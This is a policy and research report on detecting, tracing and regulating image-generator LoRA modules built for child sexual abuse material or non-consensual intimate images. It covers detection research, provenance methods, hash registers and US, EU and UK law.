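Hubs mostly rely on uploaders to say what a model came from. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documentation and fewer than 30% have a named parent model. A hub that finds an abusive full model therefore can't simply look up which models were derived from it.

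Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen showed in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) that the weights are often enough to rebuild the tree. Suppose two people train LoRAs of ranks 8 and 16 on the same base and merge each one into a full model. The merged models differ from the base by corrections of rank at most 8 and 16, but can differ from each other by a correction of rank 24. The base is therefore likely to be the closest relative of both.

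The researchers used kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, to infer which of two related models came first, because closeness doesn't show this. Extreme weights become more common while a developer trains a general model and less common when someone later specialises it, so in a family of specialised models the one with more extremes is probably the parent. A program then picks the family tree that best fits both closeness and kurtosis.

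The main tests used sets of 105 image classifiers, each with five families of three generations. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right.

| How people adapted the models | Links recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| LoRAs of various ranks | 100% |
| LoRAs of the same rank | 96% |
| Retraining all the weights | 94% |
| Some LoRAs, some full retraining | 83% |

In a deeper tree of 121 models the figure was 79%. The method was robust to tampering. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and storing half of the models at lower precision lowered it by less than 1 point. The method also recovered all but one of the links between the five official releases of Stable Diffusion 1. It wrongly identified version 1.4 as a descendant of 1.3, when the two are siblings.

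These are good results for small, tidy collections. The program needed as input the number of families and whether each model was general or specialised. It also assumed every model has a single parent, which is false for the merged models that Civitai's users like to make.

The atlas project moved closer to handling real collections by adding practical clues. Two files with identical weights are duplicates, and in 99.73% of known parent–child pairs on Hugging Face, the parent had the earlier upload date. Dates become less useful after a purge like Civitai's, because re-uploaded copies get new dates. Deletion also breaks references to source models. Of 33,870 models that others named as their source, 1,612 were missing from Hugging Face, and 3,038 references pointed to a single deleted copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A hub that removes a file should therefore keep a record of its place in the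 tree, or its descendants become harder to find.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a way to estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Their program reads a model's weights at a fixed sample of positions and stores them as a small fingerprint. Most merging methods approximate a weighted average, so the merged model's fingerprint is approximately the same weighted average of its parents' fingerprints. For example, if the parents' fingerprints are (2, 6) and (10, 4) and the merged model's is (8, 4.5), the mixture is one-quarter the first parent and three-quarters the second. In a test on a published merge, the program recovered the proportions to within 0.011. It needs the parents' fingerprints to do this. The work concerns language models, but the arithmetic is not specific to text.

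### Making test pictures

A moderator can't learn what a new module is for from any of this, but can by generating test pictures, as in the AI Forensics prototype for Spaces. Choosing the prompt is difficult because makers often tie a subject to an invented word, and a module may do very little until someone types that word.

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* proposes searching for a revealing prompt automatically. The search uses the fact that a LoRA responds far more to some inputs than to others:

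‖BAz‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ²(vⱼ · z)²

Here z is the list of numbers that represents an input, each vⱼ is a direction to which the LoRA responds, and σⱼ is the strength of that response. The LoRA responds strongly to an input that points along its strongest directions, and not at all to one at right angles to all of them. A program can calculate the response to many prompts without generating images, keep the prompts with the largest responses, vary them and repeat. It then generates images from a shortlist, with and without the LoRA, and looks for a prompt that gives consistent results that the base model alone would not produce.

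This method could expose a module titled "summer portraits" that always draws the same woman. But it looks for the module's main subject, so it could miss a lesser one that the maker added to the training set. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) describes a related method that checks whether a shared model can produce a concept the moderator already has in mind, such as a particular celebrity or company logo. That suits a hub with a list of famous faces, but it can't protect people who aren't on the list.

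Test pictures can also do harm. Generating CSAM, even as a test, is illegal in most circumstances. Mai and colleagues point out that sampling from a suspected NCII model could create new intimate images of the victim, and searching for whatever a module does most strongly makes this more likely. The alternative is to judge the module without finishing a picture.

### Reading a module without making pictures

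Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to do this from the LoRA file alone in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. In the simplest case, a LoRA's correction to one matrix has the form:

BA = γwaᵀ

The list a determines which inputs activate the LoRA, w is what the LoRA then adds to the picture's internal representation, and γ is the strength. Changing the trigger word or the strength alters a or γ but not w. Real corrections are more complicated, but a standard calculation extracts the strongest w from each matrix. The researchers joined these together and trained a simple classifier on the result, which they could do without a graphics card.

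Researchers could not lawfully train LoRAs on abuse images, so they used age as a substitute. They made 300 LoRAs from computer-generated faces of children, young people and adults, and a classifier separated the groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. Across 957 LoRAs covering faces, animals, scenes and other harmless subjects, the average was 0.976. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen example of the target higher than a randomly chosen example of something else. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

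The age classifier did not confidently misclassify any of the 627 LoRAs unrelated to age that the researchers tested. It also resisted some attempts at evasion. Heavy random noise in the weights lowered its score only from 0.992 to 0.971, and it still recognised most child-face LoRAs whose makers had hidden the subject behind a rare trigger word. But the researchers found two other evasion techniques that worked moderately well, and withheld the details to avoid helping offenders.

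A further test used LoRAs trained on mixtures of adult and child faces. The classifier rated a LoRA as more likely than not to depict children only when about 55% of its training pictures did. An offender could exploit this by adding many pictures of adults. The tests involved no sexual content, so they don't show whether the classifier would recognise a LoRA made for CSAM. The classifier might already be useful on Civitai, which bans all photorealistic depictions of children. A hub that allows innocent pictures of children would need information beyond the age of the people a LoRA depicts.

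*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) contains the only results here on real CSAM modules, which the researchers accessed through authorised organisations. Their method, Gaussian probing, loads a LoRA into its base model and feeds in random noise with no prompt. It records the activity in some of the network's internal layers over several noise-removal steps, averages the recordings, and never converts the result into a picture. A classifier then compares this average with those of known LoRAs.

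The detector caught all 18 CSAM LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for Flux. The results are impressive, but the samples are small. A detector that missed 15% of such modules would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. The test and training examples also came from the same collections, so modules from new makers with different habits could be harder to detect.

The method mistook under 1% of safe-for-work LoRAs for CSAM modules on the two Stable Diffusion models, and 4.21% on Flux. Because of computing and security constraints, the researchers used only 4 noise samples per LoRA for Flux, compared with 512 for the others. More samples might reduce the errors.

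They also showed that a classifier trained on LoRA weights can learn to detect something other than content. On Civitai, pornographic SDXL LoRAs tended to have a higher rank than others (a median of 64 compared with 32) and larger corrections. A classifier trained on compressed versions of the raw weights seemed to rely on size. When the researchers rescaled every LoRA to the same size, its AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose slightly from 0.924 to 0.943. The Security Institute's method ignores size by design. It did better than Gaussian probing on age (0.993 compared with 0.967) and slightly worse across the full range of subjects, and combining the two worked best. A hub could run the Security Institute's method, which needs less compute, on every LoRA and use probing on those that look suspicious.

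Identifying a particular person is harder than identifying a category. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) grouped 3,360 LoRAs by artistic style from their weights, and *W2T* (2026) predicted facial features of the people in the training pictures. These results suggest that a LoRA's weights contain information about whose face it was trained to generate, but Mai and colleagues list matching a module to a specific victim as an open problem. If this problem can be solved, a woman who suspects that a module depicts her could supply an ordinary photograph and find out without anyone generating a nude of her.

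Police sometimes want to know whether a suspect's model was trained on a known abuse image. Tests for this exist, and they work better on small modules that have almost memorised their training pictures than on large base models. Mai and colleagues judge the tests not yet reliable enough to use as evidence, because a court would need very few false positives.

A University of Bristol proposal would combine several of these ideas. In *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, Budd, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to determine, without generating any illegal images, whether someone has adapted a model on such images, even if the maker has disguised the prompts. Their method would have four layers: analysis of embeddings, classification of the path a model follows as it removes noise, inspection of its parameters, and neural network encoding. They recommend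 controlled experiments as future work, but none has been done yet, so the detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. The success of Gaussian probing gives reason to hope that parts of the proposal will work.

All these tests examine one module at a time, so they can't detect modules that are harmful only in combination.

### How many lawful uploads a scanner would flag

False alarms are as much of a problem for scanning modules as for scanning pictures, because nearly all uploads are lawful. Let p be the share of uploads made for CSAM, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of lawful uploads that it flags by mistake. Then:

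lawful uploads flagged per true find = f(1 − p) / (dp)

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 uploads are made for CSAM, and that the scanner detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 4.21% of the rest, its worst rate on Flux. It would find 95 abusive modules, miss 5, and flag 4,206 lawful ones, or about 44 for every abusive module it found.

Nobody knows the real share. Civitai removed 258 models optimised for CSAM in the year to April 2025, while its collection was growing by more than 100,000 models a year, so one in a thousand is at least plausible. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the scanner still detecting 95%.

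| False-alarm rate | Lawful flags per true find, if 1 in 1,000 uploads is abusive | If 1 in 10,000 is abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 44 | 443 |
| 1% | 11 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 11 |

A hub should not delete modules or report their makers when its test flags 44 lawful modules for every abusive one. It could hold flagged uploads back while it runs a second test. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 abusive modules and 177 lawful ones would remain, or about two lawful modules for each abusive one. But the mistakes would overlap, because a lawful module that one detector wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. Reviewers would also have to judge the remaining modules from names, training notes and the uploader's history, since they can't generate pictures to check.

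### From a picture back to a module

A person who finds a fake picture of herself online usually has only the picture. Whether she can trace it to a module depends mostly on the software that generated the picture.

Several popular programs for running generators at home save the prompt, settings, base model and LoRAs in the image file as ordinary text. If the text includes a LoRA's hash, an investigator can search a hub for that exact file. But the image's maker can edit or delete the text, screenshots don't contain it, and many websites strip it from every upload. An investigator therefore can't tell from missing text how someone made an image, and text that names a LoRA could be false.

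Content credentials make this kind of record harder to fake. The C2PA standard, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, lets a camera, program or online service attach a signed statement of how a file was made and edited. The signature identifies the signer and no longer matches if someone alters the file or the statement, but the signer could still have been wrong or dishonest. Someone who generates abusive pictures at home can use software that signs nothing, or remove the credentials afterwards.

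A watermark is a faint pattern in an image's pixels, so it can survive when the metadata is gone. The simplest kind is added after generation, in a separate step that someone running an open model can skip. Developers can instead train the model to produce the watermark. If they train it into the decoder, a typical LoRA doesn't alter it because the LoRA changes other parts of the generator, but the user can still swap in a different decoder. Mai and colleagues describe the research as mixed on whether further training removes watermarks from models.

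Even a durable watermark in Stable Diffusion would show only that a picture came from Stable Diffusion. Identifying a LoRA requires marking the LoRA itself. Kawamoto and colleagues cite two methods, LoRA-FP, which embeds an identifying mark during training, and LoRA-Key, which adds one through a separate, reusable LoRA. These suit makers who want to prove that others stole their work, but the maker of a module for NCII has reason to avoid them. A hub might add its own mark to every file it distributes, but it would have to show that the mark survives merging and does not spoil the pictures.

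| Trace | What it can identify | What can happen on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation data in the file | Base model and LoRAs | The user deletes or edits it |
| C2PA credentials | The program or service that signed | The user's software never adds them, or the user removes them |
| Watermark added after generation | Usually the service or base model | The user skips the step |
| Watermark trained into the base model | The base model | It often lasts longest, but retraining or a new decoder may remove it |
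| Watermark trained into a LoRA | That LoRA | It exists only if the maker or a hub added it |

All of these methods can work on a hub's own servers, because the hub controls the software. The hub can also log which account used which modules. When people run modules privately, only marks inside the weights have much chance of lasting. Those marks may still help the police because, as Mai and colleagues note, a watermarked picture on a seized computer can help show that the owner made it there rather than downloading it.

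People can also mark their photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DIAGNOSIS*, warped pictures in a way that people hardly notice but a generator learns to imitate. They could then detect that someone had trained a model on those pictures, including with a LoRA. This would suit an artist about to publish a portfolio, but it doesn't help with photographs already online, and few people would think to treat every holiday picture this way.

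If the pictures come from an online service, an investigator can request more of them. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a service that claims to run an ordinary base model. The tester requests several pictures with the same prompt and estimates how many independent ways the model could vary each one. The spread of these estimates differs between models. The test separated a base model from its LoRA versions with an AUROC of 1.000, and that whole family from unrelated models with an AUROC of 0.855, but these results cover only five LoRAs and five other models. The test can catch a company lying about having adapted its model, but it can't identify the LoRA, and nobody could lawfully use it to request CSAM.

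### What a shared register would need

Civitai checks uploads against its own list of removed modules, but Hugging Face cannot use that list unless the two companies share it. A shared register would let each hub identify modules that the others had removed. It would have caught the thousands of unaltered copies that reached Hugging Face in 2025, although uploaders would soon have learned to alter files before uploading them.

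The operator should be independent of the hubs, which compete with each other and have different rules. For CSAM the natural choice is a hotline such as the IWF, which already distributes hashes of illegal images. Modules for NCII would need an organisation that works with adult victims. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, is a possible model. It lets people hash an intimate picture on their own device, without sending it to anyone. Someone complaining about a module will seldom have the file, however, so the operator would need staff to find and assess it.

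The register should store codes that identify modules, not the modules themselves. A SHA-256 code takes up 32 bytes, so codes for 50,000 modules would fit in 1.6 megabytes. A second code that covers only the weights would detect copies with edited notes, and a sampled fingerprint of BA might detect rescaled or merged ones. Each entry should also give the base model, the date, the organisation that made the decision and the reason for it. The reason matters because Civitai bans every module of a real person, while Hugging Face allows those made with consent. Hugging Face could block a CSAM module based on the entry alone, but it would have to review a module that produces a clothed likeness.

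The list should not include victims' names. It should also not be public, because sites that archive deleted modules could use it to decide what to look for. Hubs could submit a code to check whether it is on the list without seeing the other entries.

Mistakes would do more damage because other hubs would repeat one hub's error. An exact hash match almost never picks out the wrong file, but the original decision could still be wrong, for instance if a moderator mistook an invented face for a real one. Uploaders need to know why a hub blocked their file and be able to appeal to someone other than the person who made the entry. The result of a successful appeal has to reach every hub that used the entry. Near matches from fingerprints should go to a human reviewer and never trigger automatic deletion.

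It is unclear whether any such register exists in 2026. In November, Mai and colleagues reported no equivalent for NCII models of the hash matching that platforms use for images, and no body that coordinates reports of generative-AI misuse the way computer emergency response teams coordinate reports of software flaws. Companies may exchange lists privately. If Civitai and Hugging Face were doing so in the summer of 2025, it did not stop the deleted likeness modules from reappearing.

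## What the law requires for a module as opposed to an image

When Civitai deletes a likeness module, it is usually enforcing its own rules. Most of the relevant laws cover images, so in many countries a woman has fairly clear rights if she finds a fake nude of herself, but often not if she finds a module that can make any number of them. Some newer laws also cover the tools that make the images, or the services that run those tools, but their definitions differ widely between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

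### The American duty to remove images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and this ban took effect as soon as the president signed the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images on request. Both provisions cover convincing fakes, which the Act calls "digital forgeries". The bill's January 2025 text, in the US Senate's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), defined consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud or coercion.

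Both parts of the Take It Down Act apply to depictions. *Everything you need to know about the Take It Down Act*, from the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg, lists what a picture has to show, such as a sexual act or someone's genitals. A likeness module's preview image of a clothed person does not qualify, and neither does the module itself, which is a set of matrices and depicts nothing.

A lawyer could still argue that a module is itself a visual depiction, because the Act borrows its idea of one from federal child-abuse law, which includes stored data that a computer can convert into an image. That wording fits a compressed photograph, which always converts into the same picture, but a LoRA needs a base model, a prompt and random noise, and produces a different picture each time. If its maker trained it only on clothed portraits, it also contains no nudity to convert. The argument seems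 weak for a likeness module, though it might be stronger for a module that has memorised a particular intimate photograph.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and a warning letter from the FTC (2026) sets out who has to comply. The Act covers public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and those that publish or host NCII in the regular course of business. Civitai, with its galleries of users' pictures, easily fits the first description. It is less certain that Hugging Face does, because its users mostly share models and datasets, and the Act's examples of user content are messages, videos, images, games and audio. But the list is not exhaustive, so a court could well find that Hugging Face is covered.

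To make a valid request, the person has to identify the intimate picture, state in good faith that she did not consent to it and give her contact details, according to the National Law Review. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find known copies. If a hub displays a nude preview of her, it must take down the preview but can leave the module online. Someone can use the module to make a slightly different nude a minute later. That isn't a copy of the first, so she has to find it and send another request.

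The first enforcement has the same limitation. On 20 May 2026, the day after the deadline, the FTC wrote to 12 "nudify" websites that it did not name publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). It told them they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave people no way to request removal, and that they risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. A site could fix that problem by adding a form and still undress people in photographs.

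The FTC also reminded the sites of its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which it had used in a 2018 case about intimate images. Because that power does not depend on finding a particular picture, the FTC could argue that selling an undressing tool is itself unfair. That argument would be easier to make against a nudification site than against a hub that stores millions of lawful files. Victims can help the FTC choose cases by reporting platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no removal process (FTC, 2026).

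### Immunity for stored files and for generated pictures

American hubs have a strong defence against many private lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, such as a module that a user trained and uploaded. A person who sues a hub merely for storing and listing such a module will therefore probably lose, but can still sue the uploader. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims.

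Hosted generation is different because the hub helps make the picture. Its computers turn a sentence the user typed into, for example, an image of a naked woman. Section 230 does not protect content that a company created or developed, even in part. A hub could argue that it only provides a neutral tool, and that the user chose the prompt and the modules. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the immunity would not cover AI-generated content. His remark was not a ruling, but it fits the wording of the law better than the hub's argument does.

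This gives hubs a bad incentive. They are probably safer from lawsuits when they distribute files than when they host generation, even though they can prevent the most abuse when they host it. A better law would protect hubs that run models with good filters and require more of those that distribute likeness modules.

### State laws that cover tools

Almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Most of these laws cover making or sharing images. Tennessee and California have gone further in their civil law.

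Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, responded to musicians' fears about cloned voices, but its wording also describes a likeness module almost exactly. It allows lawsuits against anyone who makes available a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorised it. The Act applies even if the module doesn't produce nudity and the person isn't famous.

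The law is much harder to use against a hub than against the uploader. The hub is liable only if it knows the likeness is unauthorised, which it may not until someone complains, and it would also claim immunity under Section 230. The victim could answer that Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and that a right in one's own likeness qualifies. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether the exception covers state-law rights, so the outcome may depend on where the victim sues. The court covering Pennsylvania and New Jersey has allowed such a claim under state law, while the one covering California limits the exception to federal intellectual property.

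California changed its law in 2025 to put pressure on companies that keep deepfake-pornography services running. People can sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly assists the abuse. If a supplier receives evidence about such a service and still supports it after 30 days, the law presumes that the supplier is liable. This could affect a web host or payment company that works with a nudification site. The presumption is less useful against a general hub because it applies to services whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes.

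### The European ban on systems

The most ambitious of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026. It added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, one on AI systems that generate NCII and one on systems that generate CSAM. Neither was in the European Commission's original proposal. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in the spring of 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The bans have applied since 2 December.

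A supplier breaks the law if generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. A supplier with no such intention also breaks it if three things are true:

- the system's design, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- users can get that outcome without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

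Most of the image-editing models AI Forensics tested seem to meet the first two conditions, since a plain instruction was enough to make them undress someone. If a Space runs one of those models without an effective filter, its author now has a serious legal problem. The regulation's recitals (its introductory notes) suggest safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and a way to report abuse.

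The law is much less clear about a module on its own, because its ban applies to AI *systems*. The original AI Act's recitals describe a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A LoRA is not even a complete model. On this reading, a maker could upload an undressing LoRA without supplying a system.

The Swedish digital-rights commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) argues that the law may cover someone who adapts an open model and supplies a finished system for undressing people, but that it does not obviously cover distributing the weights alone. It also points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited practices, so a maker who gives away a finished tool with its code is not exempt.

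The ban could still reasonably cover some modules. A LoRA published with a link to the right base model, a ready-made workflow and a prompt that removes clothes is a nudification tool that the user only has to assemble. Excluding it because the user has to load two files would make the ban very easy to avoid. The recitals also mention open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, so the legislators evidently had some openly distributed systems in mind. But a likeness LoRA with no instructions is much further from being a system, and a regulator would have to stretch the text to cover it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the final version could settle part of this question.

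### When a hub counts as a provider

The AI Act places most of the responsibility on the provider. *Chapter II* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as a person or company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay.

A hub that offers an image generator under its own brand therefore looks like a provider. A regulator would consider its menu of modules, among other features, when asking whether NCII was foreseeable. A hub that only stores a stranger's LoRA does not fit the definition, because it neither developed the file nor offers it as its own product. Spaces fall in between. Someone who builds an undressing Space and publishes it under their own name would most naturally count as the provider, even if they are an unpaid hobbyist, and Hugging Face could argue that it is only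 the host.

The ban also covers use, but probably not by private individuals acting in a personal capacity. The amendment prohibits use by a "deployer", and it did not change the AI Act's definition of that word, which excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. Alexandersson's claim that it is now illegal for private individuals to use AI tools for this purpose is therefore doubtful. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph probably isn't violating the AI Act, though they may well be committing a crime under national law.

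People can complain to the authorities about a banned system or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National regulators and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions about nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). It did not announce any questions to a hub that day.

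The DSA is also more useful for a stored module. It requires every hosting service, whatever its size, to let people report specific items they consider illegal and to decide on those reports promptly and carefully. An item can be any information a user has stored, so a LoRA qualifies just as a photograph does. The reporter still has to explain which law the item breaks. A host that knows about illegal material and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability. *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) treats the two laws as separate kinds of protection, with the AI Act for prevention and the DSA for reporting and remedies. This reading is sensible because a victim who wants one file removed shouldn't have to prove that a regulator could ban a whole system.

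### The British offences

In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create or solicit an intimate image of an adult without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026). The offence covers someone who asks a stranger on a forum for a fake nude of a colleague, but not a request for a LoRA trained on clothed photographs, because a LoRA isn't an image. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try the offence.

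Laws elsewhere also target pictures and videos. Bailie describes South Korea's as one of the most comprehensive, with up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing, buying or watching one.

British legislators have also written offences for tools. The delayed offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. It includes electronic information made or adapted to help create such images. That wording suits LoRAs well, because a file can help create an image even if it does nothing without a base model. The EU's term "AI system" leaves much more room to argue about whether a LoRA is covered.

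The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on further offences, for tools that create or share fake intimate images of adults. A "purported" intimate image looks like a real intimate photograph but isn't one. The guidance's publication on 15 October suggests that the offences were in force by then or soon would be, although guidance cannot bring an offence into force. The offences seem likely to cover a LoRA that its maker openly advertises for undressing women. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove that a LoRA advertised with clothed portraits was that kind of tool.

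These offences also affect hubs through the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and remove it swiftly once they know about it. "Content" includes data of any kind, so a module can count, but a module is illegal content only if an act such as possessing or supplying it is a crime. Each new offence about tools therefore expands what a hub has to remove. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

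More changes may follow. On 2 December the government asked for evidence on what else it should do about degrading and abusive behaviour online (Ministry of Justice, *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026).

### A clothed likeness module of a private person

Suppose a schoolteacher finds a LoRA of herself on a hub. Someone using a pseudonym trained it on her holiday photographs, and every preview shows her fully dressed. She has found no nude images of herself, but she can guess that a stranger might want the file to make them.

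In the United States she can't use the 48-hour rule, because she has no intimate picture to identify. Her quickest option is to report the module under the hub's rules. Civitai bans all likenesses of real people, and Hugging Face requires consent, but no federal law sets a deadline for either company to act on her report. If the uploader used her own selfies as previews, she probably owns the copyright and can send a copyright notice, which hubs have a strong legal reason to act on quickly. That would remove the selfies, though not necessarily the LoRA. She may also be able to sue the uploader under a state law like Tennessee's, but she would first need a court order to identify them, which takes time and money.

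European data protection law gives her a better claim. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and it normally has a month to respond. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that a generative model adapted to imitate one person's voice from recordings cannot count as anonymous. A LoRA that exists to reproduce one woman's face seems no different. The hub might say that the LoRA contains only numbers and no data about her, but the Board rejected a similar argument.

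The hub might also argue that the uploader, not the hub, is responsible for the data. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence from an online marketplace where someone had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. A model hub works differently from a marketplace, so the ruling does not decide a claim against a hub, but it helps the person bringing one.

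She can send a DSA notice on the same day, explaining that the file uses her data unlawfully. The hub must decide promptly, though the law sets no deadline in hours. The AI Act would help her less, because a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider wrote in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, and clothed previews give the uploader a convenient defence. Other evidence, such as a sexual tag, a suggested prompt or a message on another site, would help her more.

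The UK has kept a very similar data-protection law, so she can request erasure there too and normally expect an answer within a month. She can also use the complaints process that the Online Safety Act requires, but the hub may reply that the LoRA is not illegal content.

Her position improves everywhere if she finds a fake nude:

| Where she is | If she finds only the clothed module | If she also finds a fake nude on the hub |
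|---|---|---|
| United States | The hub's own rules, with no federal deadline; perhaps a state-law claim against the uploader | Removal of the picture within 48 hours, if the Act covers the hub |
| European Union | Erasure request, normally answered within a month; DSA notice, decided promptly | The same routes with a much stronger case; also a complaint about the system that made the picture |
| England and Wales | Erasure request, normally answered within a month | Swift removal as illegal content; a police report about whoever created it |

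In all three places, the law is stricter about one picture than about a file that can produce thousands. If lawmakers want to help the subject of a likeness module before anyone makes a nude image of her, they should give her a right to have the module removed within a fixed time, without having to prove a sexual purpose. She would only have to show that the module reproduces her appearance and that she did not agree to it.

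### Objections to regulating tools

Developers of general-purpose generators worry about liability for what other people do with them. A good image editor has to handle bodies and clothes, and nobody can foresee every misuse. The EU law partly allows for this concern. Its recitals state that the ban should not stop providers from developing a system's technical capabilities, and a general-purpose tool is lawful if it has reasonable safeguards. This seems a fair compromise for a hosted service, which can add a filter, but it works less well for someone who publishes code that others will run. It is unclear whether deleting a filter or loading a LoRA would count as a "significant technical modification".

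The EU ban leaves room for satire because it doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or any picture that shows no intimate parts or sexual activity. People can still use a LoRA of Vladimir Putin to dress him as a baby, for example. But the ban has no exception for a realistic nude of a politician, even one that makes a political point. American criminal law is more lenient, since publishing a fake of an adult is a crime only if, among other conditions, what it shows is not a matter of public concern. The removal process has no such condition. The law firm ZwillGen notes that platforms following the process are protected if they remove apparent NCII that turns out to be lawful, but risk penalties if they leave illegal pictures up. Most will therefore delete a doubtful picture. Some realistic nude satire will be lost, but that loss is small compared with what victims suffer, and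 satirists have many other ways to mock the powerful. A right to remove clothed likeness modules would need a wider exception for public figures than the EU's rule on nudes has.

Adult performers and artists have reason to fear broad rules after their experience with payment companies, but the legal bans are narrower than those companies' demands. They don't cover sexual images of invented adults, and consensual images of real adults remain lawful, as Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports. Proving consent is difficult because the EU requires it to be explicit and specific to the generation in question. A performer who sells a LoRA of her own body to a thousand customers cannot approve every picture they make, and a general licence may not be specific enough. The Commission could solve this in its guidelines by accepting a signed,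 revocable licence that lists permitted uses.

Small sites say they can't staff a complaints desk at all hours. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't exempt them, and its 48-hour deadline is short for a volunteer who runs a forum alone. In Europe, the DSA exempts small companies from several duties, though not from accepting notices, and the AI Act caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. A full exemption would be a mistake, because archive sites with very few staff can hold thousands of copies, and a victim is no better off when the site hosting her likeness is small. Regulators could instead give small hosts a simple standard form and a shared list of known files.

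Many of the worst services operate from other countries, and a fine does little to deter an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe. On 3 December, a day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, though, because its complaint process had only just opened. In Germany, Köver (2026) asked in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* who would enforce the ban and how likely it was to succeed.

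Regulators have more influence over the companies those operators depend on, which is why the Commission started with app stores and a search engine. They can also influence hubs, which have names, staff and business to lose. Civitai cited the Online Safety Act when it blocked British visitors in 2025, so national laws can affect a foreign hub. However, the block did not remove any modules. A British woman whose likeness was on the site could no longer easily look for modules of her, while people in other countries could still download them.
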